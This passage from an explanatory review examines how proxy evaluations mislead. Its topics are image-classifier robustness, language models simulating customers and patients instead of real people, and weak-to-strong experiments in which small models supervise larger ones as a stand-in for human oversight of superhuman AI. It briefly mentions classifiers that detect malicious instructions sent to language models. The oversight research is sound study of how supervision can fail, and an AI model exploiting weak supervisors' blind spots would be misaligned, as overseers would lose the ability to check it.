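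The model also assumes that the clouds keep their shape, which may explain why adding independent random noise to every pixel gave one of the worst fits on CIFAR-10, with an R² of 0.44. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

They found no line at all in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals in which a classifier must detect tumours. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among classifiers that were right 95% of the time on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

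### When better at home means worse elsewhere

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained by the dataset's makers and retrained the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data and with ten random seeds. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals usually had lower accuracy at the new one. The differences at the familiar hospitals were small, but an engineer who followed the common practice of keeping the version that scored best there would often have kept a worse one for the new hospital.

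The downward slopes disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. They argue that earlier researchers missed inverse correlations because of how they had selected their models. Four of five further datasets also showed inverse correlations, to varying degrees.

The cause is a shortcut, like the surgical ink in the skin-lesion photographs, but this one misleads the model in deployment, whereas the ink just disappears. If cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the training photographs, and the reverse is true in deployment, relying on the background helps the model on photographs like the training ones but causes errors in deployment.

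Wrong labels can strengthen the effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world gave a misleading clue to the right answer, and corrupted many of the training labels. Among models that had learned every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher home accuracy did worse on the shifted data. The relationship was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use details unrelated to the real answer, and those details may change in deployment. In a simpler artificial experiment, adding training data with the same share of wrong labels raised home accuracy and lowered accuracy on the shifted data.

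Straight lines are common, which is puzzling if shortcuts are so harmful. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) similarly found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that carefully conducted ordinary training did as well on seven datasets as methods designed for unfamiliar data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks don't test for shortcuts, so such results don't show that shortcuts rarely matter in practice. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them will pass any test in which cows still stand on grass. A test can expose the shortcut only if the link between cows and grass becomes much weaker or reverses.

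They prove that a strong positive line should not appear when this condition holds, then show that most popular benchmarks have one. In a later version of the paper, they recommend building tests from events that break shortcuts naturally, such as a pandemic. Their argument applies to claims that a method removes shortcuts. The older benchmarks can still be useful for forecasting, because in some deployments the shortcut will still hold, as when the cows are standing on grass.

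A straight-line trend across a whole dataset can also hide groups of examples where the trend reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They then used a search program to look for a subset on which models with higher home accuracy did worse.

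| Shifted data | Correlation with home accuracy, all examples | Same, on the selected subset | Subset's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 0.89 | −0.77 | 16% |
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 0.86 | −0.60 | 77% |

In the X-ray data, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. The search also found this reversal in a subset containing about half of a dataset of online comments, but only in a small subset of one set of drawings.

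The program searched for reversals, so it was likely to find some. But Salaudeen and colleagues also checked the subsets on models that weren't used in the search, and random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. Examples that most models got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the subsets are not just the hardest images. A hospital whose patients resemble the selected subset could choose the most accurate model and get one of the worst for its own patients, but it is hard to know in advance which hospitals those are.

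### Whether ImageNet progress carried over

For a decade, researchers designed image classifiers largely to score higher on ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether this effort helped with practical tasks. They took 19 network designs with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, trained each one further on the images for a given task, and scored it on that task. The table covers the designs above 70% and shows how many points a 10-point gain on ImageNet added to each task's score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

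| Task | Gain per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in human cells | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land in satellite images | 0.0 |

The eye-photograph task still had room for improvement, so the near-zero gain there did not mean it was already nearly solved. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images more widely raised the score by about 3 points, far more than a better ImageNet design did. Earlier work had found consistent gains from better ImageNet models on a dozen other datasets, all from the web. Fang and colleagues infer that ImageNet accuracy is a good guide to performance on other collections of web photographs and a weaker one for images that specialists collect for their work.

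A different experiment makes ImageNet look much more reliable. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible, keeping only its size and number of categories. They trained well-known network designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that there were six designs. Six items can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance. Each design also improved on earlier ones by a similar amount on both datasets.

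These results are compatible because the studies compared different things. ImageNot matches ImageNet in scale, while the practical tasks had between 2 and 28 categories and sometimes only a few thousand training images. The range of models also matters. Fang and colleagues also saw what looked like strong trends across all 19 designs, and these became doubtful only among the designs above 70%, the ones a developer would now choose between.

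Rankings also held when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's own test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that in one version of the new set, none of the thirteen best classifiers moved by more than one place. Estimates of the drop in accuracy vary much more. Basart and colleagues cite a fall of 11 to 14 points on the new set, ImageNetV2, but also a later analysis that estimated only 3.6 points after correcting for biases in how the images were selected. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, also found that accuracy depends on how images are selected. When they chose images by their captions alone, ImageNet models did significantly worse. People who choose images by eye tend to pick stereotypical ones, which are easier to classify.

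### Language models and models that read images

Newer tests on language models give less reason to expect a line. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At many points during training, they measured each model on its home test and on seven other datasets for the same task. They then subtracted the score predicted from home accuracy, much as Taori and colleagues had done, and checked whether a model that did better than expected on one dataset also did so on another.

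There was no general pattern. Performance on two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86% on one unfamiliar dataset and 50%, no better than guessing, on another. The models learned from at most 128 examples, and several were close to guessing on some datasets, where noise would weaken any correlation. The result may not hold for today's leading systems, because the largest models had about 30 billion parameters and all the datasets concerned one task.

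Testers can change a text dataset artificially by rewording it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy on benchmark questions with how consistently they answered paraphrases of those questions. More accurate models tended to be more consistent among those with more than 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but less consistent among smaller ones (−0.51). A team that studied only small models to save compute would have got the direction of the relationship wrong for large ones.

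Natural changes between text datasets are still hard to overcome. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that detect malicious instructions to a language model. One scored 8.4 points lower when tested on a dataset left out of its training. Seven standard remedies changed the score by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. According to the paper, the remedies helped little because the features that reveal which dataset a message came from overlap with those that reveal an attack, and removing the first also damages the second.

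Researchers testing models that answer questions about images have mostly extended the older practice of damaging test images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that such models are highly sensitive to geometric changes and resizing, which ImageNet-C barely covers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 kinds of damage in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated, so a high score on undamaged images is not a safe substitute for testing robustness.

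The drop in accuracy can be misleading. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 19 kinds of corruption. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right, so a tester who recorded only the surrogate gap would have counted this as an improvement.

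Large losses also occur without artificial damage. In *OODBench* (2026), the older model GPT-4o scored 87% on familiar kinds of images but 75% and 59% on two sets of unfamiliar ones. Benchmarks of damaged images alone can't show whether the models that handle artificial rotation best also lose the least on unfamiliar images. Researchers would have to test the same models on both, as Basart and colleagues did with their blurry photographs.

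## Simulated users as stand-ins for people

A customer's next message depends on what the chatbot has just written, so testing a chatbot on whole conversations requires someone to reply to it. In agent benchmarks, that is usually a second language model. Image classifiers don't need this because a photograph doesn't react to them, so testers can add fog to it once and use it on every model.

In τ-bench, the second model plays a customer by following a paragraph of instructions, for example to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one. The agent never sees this paragraph and has to find out what the customer wants. When people play the customer instead, they get the same paragraph and nothing else changes, so any difference in the agent's success beyond chance comes from how the customer behaves.

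### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. They covered the full set three times, with a different group each time. They also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. Of these, 27 were general-purpose, and developers had fine-tuned the other four to imitate users or write like people. The agent in the main comparison was always GPT-5.2.

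The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. A company that relied on that simulator would have overestimated the agent's success rate by 14 points. The sampling error in the human figure is only about 2 points.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to simulated customers who make the agent's job easy. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's messages. GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages, while people used them in 15%. Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at the start, and they rarely accused the agent of anything when a conversation went badly.

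In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. A human participant gave only a name and postcode when the agent asked for identification, wasn't sure which order the purifier was in, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method, and finished in three. In an airline task, the agent found bookings that did not match the trip in the instructions. The participant kept repeating that the reservation was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add bags to one of those bookings anyway.

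The four specialised simulators were exceptions, because the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because these small models had trouble following complicated instructions, not because they were realistic. One of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A simulator that forgets the customer's request can lower the agent's score as much as a difficult customer can.

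Even a perfect forecast of the τ-bench score would not show how satisfied customers will be. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Simulated opinions are a poor substitute for the participants' own. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it overestimated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the rating scale and its human-likeness by 55%.

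### Resembling people and predicting success

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into a *User-Sim Index* (USI), which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts measure behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives out information, how the customer asks for and offers clarification, and how the customer reacts to errors. For each feature, such as the share of polite messages, they compare the simulator's figure M with the human figure H:

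similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

With 49% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for people, the similarity in politeness is 48. The fifth part, Eval, measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent agree with people's. The sixth concerns success rates. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate an *expected calibration error* (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of tasks at a level) × |success with simulator − success with people|

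An ECE of 0.10 means that the simulated success rate at a given level is typically 10 points away from the human one, in either direction. The index is the average of the six parts:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)] ÷ 6

where D1 to D4 are the behaviour scores. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except within the GPT series.

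The published scores give a developer choosing a simulator little reason to expect that the most human-like one on this index will give the most accurate success rates. The correlation between the average of the four behaviour scores and the calibration error is only about −0.15 across the 31 simulators, and about zero among the 27 general-purpose models. If resembling people made a simulator's success rates more accurate, the correlation would be strongly negative.

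Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error, 0.081, the same as the figure for people compared with other people, but only three simulators had a lower index. GPT-5.1 had the second-highest average for behaviour but a calibration error of 0.172. Some of this mismatch is noise, because most of the calibration errors are close together and each is uncertain by about 0.02 or 0.03.

There are also reasons to expect a mismatch. Many of the features in the index, such as how often a customer uses dashes, probably don't affect whether the agent changes the right order. The simulator's errors can also cancel out. A simulator that gives every detail at once makes the task easier, but if it also leaves out part of the request, the agent's success rate may be close to its rate with human customers even though the simulator behaves differently from them.

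### Dialect, country and difficulty

*Lost in Simulation* tested an older agent, GPT-4o, and looked more closely at who the customers were. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of 18 retail tasks. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the agent five times on each candidate task, with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successful runs, from zero to five, so simulated success on the 18 tasks averaged 50%.

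With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The overall difference is small, but the errors were larger on some groups of tasks, in both directions. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. On tasks where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of Americans.

Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% in simulation has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Some tasks probably landed in the lowest level through bad luck and would have done better in another five runs with the same simulator. Repeating the simulated runs on the chosen tasks would show how much of the understatement on hard tasks remains.

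An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgraded its simulator between two versions of an agent could mistake that 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

The errors also depend on which people the simulator stands in for. The researchers compared white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. All participants in the other countries were aged 18 to 34.

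| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The simulated average of 50% is almost exactly right for the first group and 11 points too high for the second. The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but with this design they couldn't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

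Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of the human ones. With people, the more common cause was a mistake or misunderstanding by the user. A team that studied only simulated failures might focus on how the agent carries out clear requests, even though its real customers need more help explaining what they want.

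### How far the two studies agree

| | Zhou and colleagues | *Lost in Simulation* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | 165, airline and retail | 18, retail |
| Success with people in the US | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Success with simulated customers | up to 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Calibration error with GPT-4o as customer | 0.096 | 0.151 |

Both studies found that simulated customers are much more polite than real ones and usually overstate the agent's success. The sizes of the overstatement aren't directly comparable, because the 14 points is the largest among 31 simulators and the 5 points comes from a single simulator. The calibration errors aren't directly comparable either, since the studies used different tasks and sorted them by difficulty in different ways. Only the smaller study supports the claim that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks. Zhou and colleagues report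 their calibration errors without a sign, so their figures don't show whether the simulators overstated or understated success on those tasks.

Neither study had people test more than one agent, so neither can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, which is the main use of a benchmark. If simulators added 14 points to every agent's score, the ranking would stay the same. But an agent that is good at asking for missing details would gain less from a customer who volunteers everything, and could lose its lead over an agent that rarely asks. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a subset of the tasks to check the ranking.

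### Prompting for a more difficult customer

The easiest remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini as the customer. They prompted it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
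| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Similarity index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as the researchers intended. But it expressed too much uncertainty, and its success rates moved further from the human ones. Zhou and colleagues note that one small experiment doesn't rule out that a different prompt could work better.

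*Lost in Simulation* describes two similar attempts, also with mixed results. Asking the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 6.2 points for Indian participants but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a typical name and home city from each country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. Without results from human participants, a developer would not have known which changes to keep.

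### Patients who leave out symptoms

Medical advice is a harder test for simulated users, because the person has to describe the problem and then decide what to do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, often an internet search.

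When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing a course of action than people without an assigned model, and worse at naming conditions.

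Information was lost when participants described their symptoms and again when they gave their final answers. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models still named a relevant condition in roughly 66 to 73% of all conversations, but participants often didn't include it in their final answers. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of the suggestions were correct.

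Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real participants and varied less in their results, and their scores for each model and scenario correlated only weakly with the human scores. A simulated patient may recognise the right diagnosis in a list because the language model playing it has medical knowledge that most patients lack. Medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions were no better a substitute for human participants. The models sometimes scored above 80% on these questions where participants using those models scored below 20%.

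All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But a hospital could not use these simulated patients to check this, because they did not reveal the problem in the models that had it.

### Simulators built from real conversations

Several teams have tried to make simulators more realistic by using records of real users. Most of them measure success by how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), for example, compares real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions, including length, emotion and errors.

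In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with a chatbot. They sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad version, which misread keywords and focused on irrelevant details. In an unusually demanding test, they trained a simulator only on conversations with the good chatbot, then had it talk to the bad one to see whether it showed as much dissatisfaction as people had.

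*ConvApparel* compared three simulators: one given only a written prompt, one shown similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and one fine-tuned on the human conversations. The prompted simulator stayed polite and patient with the bad chatbot, while the other two became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, according to Google's summary of the project, also titled *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). A trained classifier could still identify nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial.

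The test with the bad chatbot is more informative than a comparison of writing styles because it checks whether simulated shoppers react as people do when the system changes, and developers need a simulator to get that right when they try out a new version. But the researchers did not test whether a developer could use simulated shoppers to forecast how a new chatbot would do with real ones. Meshi and Goldman say it is still an open question how realistic a simulator must be to train a good chatbot. Meshi and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Bernard and Balog that making a simulator as similar as possible to people does not necessarily make it better at predicting a system's performance.

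Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, extracted 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Each profile lists writing habits, such as leaving out full stops or repeating words, with examples. The researchers gave simulators these profiles, and a language model judged whether the simulated and real conversations matched on five dimensions. The average match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. The rate for technical knowledge was already 93% and did not change, while the average for the other four dimensions rose from about 7% to 33%.

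Adding profiles to τ-bench's simulated customers lowered the agent's success rate by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, averaged over six simulators. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a realistic stress test. If standard simulators are too easy, scores should fall, but the experiment compares simulated customers only with each other, so it can't show that the lower scores are closer to those with human customers. The effects ranged from a loss of 15.5 points to a gain of 7.3. The researchers report that the simulator with the largest loss ignored the profile instructions altogether, so more realistic behaviour can't explain that loss.

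Their results also show how much a simulator's score depends on details unrelated to the agent. Some τ-bench instructions include a mood, such as being extremely distraught. Llama 3 responded with stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. Removing such instructions raised average success on retail tasks by 7 points, twice the effect of adding the profiles.

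### Where realism improved the forecast

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested whether a more realistic simulator gives more accurate results for conversational search systems. A prompted model playing the user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8 and relied on the earlier conversation to supply the rest. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on real messages, then trained it further on the messages it wrote that a classifier rated most human. By the end, a classifier could not tell the model's messages from real ones, and no prompt they tried came close to that result.

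They then compared how well the search system served real and simulated users, using a standard score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the results. The table covers the cases where real users' searches found little.

| Simulated user | Overestimate of the search score |
|---|---|
| Prompted model | 0.136 |
| Model prompted to be brief | 0.087 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.014 |

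The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The prompted model found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users found none, so a company using it would have missed many of the system's failures. Shortening the messages removed only about a third of the error, which suggests that what users ask for matters more than how much they write. However, the real messages used for training and testing came from the same collection, so the fine-tuned model may be less accurate for a different group of users.

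Realism did not matter for ranking search systems. The researchers ranked twelve systems using a separate part of the simulator that judges how relevant the retrieved passages are. The rankings agreed with those of expert assessors on about 83% of pairs for one year's data and about 95% for two others, and removing the description of the user made little difference. A team that only wanted to choose between clearly different systems would not have needed the fine-tuned user.

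*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of an assistant, one trained with a role-playing model as the user and the other with a model fine-tuned on real WildChat messages. Language-model judges scored each assistant from 0 to 100 in conversations with several simulators, including one that the researchers had fine-tuned on separate data and not used to train either assistant.

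| Simulator used for testing | Original assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The researchers also had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the original in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the one trained with the role-player in 57.3%.

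Tests with the role-player therefore showed a gain of 20 points that people did not notice, and almost no difference between two assistants that people could tell apart. With the unused fine-tuned simulator, the assistant that people preferred scored higher. The other assistant still showed a gain of 12 points, though some of that may reflect the preferences of the language-model judges.

Suh and colleagues suggest testing assistants with simulators that weren't used to train them, much as roboticists test controllers in a second simulator. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) had already warned that a dialogue system fitted too closely to one simulated user may do badly with another, or with real people.

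## Weak models supervising stronger ones

To study whether people could supervise an AI system whose work they can't evaluate, a team has a weak model stand in for the people and a stronger model stand in for the system. The team uses stand-ins because it can't run the real test, whereas a team that doubts its simulated customers can hire real ones.

Burns and colleagues introduced this experiment in 2023. It uses a task with known answers, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, and it takes three training runs:

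1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on true answers. This *weak supervisor* then labels a new set of examples, making some mistakes.
2. They fine-tune a large model on those labels, mistakes included. This model is the *student*.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on the true answers. Its score, the *strong ceiling*, shows what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

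They score all three models on fresh questions and calculate the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, and the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

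The surrogate gap here is the ceiling minus the student's score, or 5 points. PGR measures the surrogate gap relative to the distance between supervisor and ceiling, so the same PGR can correspond to different surrogate gaps. With a supervisor at 40%, a PGR of 0.75 would mean a surrogate gap of 10 points. PGR also becomes unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. If they score 78% and 80%, a one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

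A student can beat its supervisor because it has already learned a lot in *pretraining*, when a model learns from a very large body of text. The weak labels may only need to indicate which part of that knowledge the researchers want it to use. But the student may also learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, because its training rewards this.

Nobody can calculate a PGR for people supervising work they can't evaluate, because the calculation requires true answers. A forecast therefore has to assume that people relate to the more capable system much as the weak model relates to the strong one.

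### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest, GPT-4, took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Companies use models trained on this last task, called reward models, to train chatbots.

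| Task | PGR from training directly on weak labels | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the weakest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when the two models were closer in size | Training through a chain of intermediate models |
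| Chatbot preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the replies without the preferences |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of models, but the share of the performance gap they recovered (PGR) depended heavily on the task. It was lowest for chatbot preferences, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Even someone who fully accepted the analogy with human supervision would not have known which PGR to expect.

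The confidence remedy had the largest effect. It replaces each training label with a mixture:

new label = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own current answer

Suppose the weak supervisor gives a statement a 40% chance of being true, while the student predicts that it is true. For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own prediction, is 0.75, so the new label is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The student can then keep its own prediction where it differs from the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training on these mixed labels raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly reduced performance for small students, and no remedy worked on all three tasks. Burns and colleagues presented the remedies as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice.

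### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the experiment with a Qwen1.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising a Llama 3 model of 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) reports the effect in those three areas too. The basic result therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or on the original choice of tasks.

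Attempts to improve on ordinary training with weak labels were less successful. EleutherAI had the student relabel its own training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but this brought no consistent gain. It also tried simple classifiers that took the strong model's internal activity as input. These were used to replace the student, to correct the weak labels, or to discard the 10% of labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions. All three approaches did poorly compared with ordinary training. The confidence remedy beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but its average benefit was not statistically significant.

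This is consistent with the earlier result, because Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit from the confidence remedy in models of roughly this size. But a researcher who tested the remedy only on small models might have dropped it, even though it works well on large ones. EleutherAI concluded that anyone using such methods on a more capable system would need a "validation set", a source of answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision, to check whether the system had learned the right thing.

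### Copying a supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues pointed out two differences between their experiment and the case it stands for, either of which could make the PGRs too optimistic. The first is that future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than today's models imitate the mistakes of weak models. A model trained on a great deal of human writing will probably be good at predicting people's answers, including their mistakes. The student models had no comparable training on their supervisors' output.

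Even so, the students copied some of their weak supervisors' mistakes. On the language datasets, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but the researchers needed the true answers to find that moment. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, which is encouraging only if human mistakes are as hard for large models to learn as the weak supervisors' mistakes were.

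Later studies confirm that students copy their supervisors' mistakes within the experiment itself. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found that training students directly on weak labels led to this copying, which limited their accuracy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found the same problem and reduced it on two mathematics benchmarks by improving both the labels and the questions, which raised the PGR to as high as 1 for some models.

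Other work has examined which mistakes a student picks up. According to the mathematical analysis in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the similarity between supervisor and student strongly predicts how much the student gains. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on its own labels gave substantially better results than training it on equally accurate labels with random mistakes. To be a good stand-in for people, a weak model would therefore have to match their accuracy and also make mistakes that the student finds as easy or as hard to learn as human ones.

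*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about human opinions. It studied methods for getting correct answers from a model without any labels, or with labels only for easy questions. The model saw pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, along with a character who agreed with one solution chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

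In another test, Canavan and colleagues asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, and nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They did not test weak-to-strong training, though they note that it relies on similar techniques. Their results make the worry about imitation more plausible, because these methods found a person's opinion more easily than the truth.

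Some newer methods also depend on information that a human supervisor can't provide. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak model's internal activity to identify labels that are likely to be correct, trains the student only on those, and reports nearly lossless results. A team supervising with people would need another way to tell which human judgements to trust, so a high PGR from this method is poor evidence about human supervision.

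### Answers the student has already read

The second difference, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, is that the strong models' pretraining data probably included human answers to similar questions. Simple science questions, for example, are common on the internet. A system that exceeds human ability may have knowledge that no one has written down, and training on weak labels may be much less effective at eliciting it.

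Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment without this leakage. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer image models that had learned from pictures without category labels. These student models still did much better than AlexNet. So a student can beat its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining, at least in image classification, which is a task people can also do.

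Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined how the effect develops during pretraining. They took 154 versions of one language model and 317 of another, saved at different points, and trained each on labels from a smaller model to judge which replies were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions failed to beat their supervisors. Performance improved with further pretraining and eventually levelled off.

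This shows that pretraining matters, but it can't separate the effect of training on the answers from the effect of becoming more capable in general. An early version of a large model isn't yet strong, and it might do badly with true labels too. To isolate leakage, researchers would need two equally capable models, only one of which had been pretrained on human answers to the task.

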